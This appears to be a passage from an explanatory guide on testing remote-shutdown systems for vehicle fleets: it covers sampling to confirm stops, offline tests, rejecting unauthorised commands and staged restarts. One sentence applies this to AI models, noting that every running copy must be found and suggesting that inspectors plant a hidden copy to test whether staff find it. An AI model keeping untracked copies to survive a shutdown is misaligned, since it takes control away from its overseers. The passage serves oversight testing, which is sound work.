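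To measure the share of units reached, the buyer needs to check the machines themselves, because a server may report success as soon as it has sent the command. If 300 cars chosen at random all stop, the buyer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet would have failed under the same conditions. For an AI model, the hard part is finding every copy, as it was for OpenAI. An inspector could test this by starting an extra copy without telling the staff who will run the shutdown, then checking whether they find it.

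The tester should run several tests without a network, because losing the connection before an order arrives is different from losing it halfway through. These tests should record where each car stops and how long it waits before acting on its own. If the design uses an expiring permission, one test should cut the power and the network together and measure how long the machines take to restart.

The machines should reject unauthorised orders, such as one from a former employee's account, an old order sent again, an order meant for a different vehicle, or a fleet-wide order with one approval too few. Each attempt should also leave a log entry and alert somebody. The tester should include genuine orders, since a system that refused every command would otherwise pass the test.

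A safe restart can be harder than the stop. If every car sets off the moment the connection returns, the jam may move to the next junction, and any fault that justified the halt may still be there. A small group should restart first and be watched before the rest are released. The order matters because stopped cars can block one another. Service centres and support lines should expect a rush; Intoxalock warned customers of longer waits after its systems came back. The buyer should also try a restart with the supplier's servers switched off, and repeat all the tests after any major software update, because the update could change the results.
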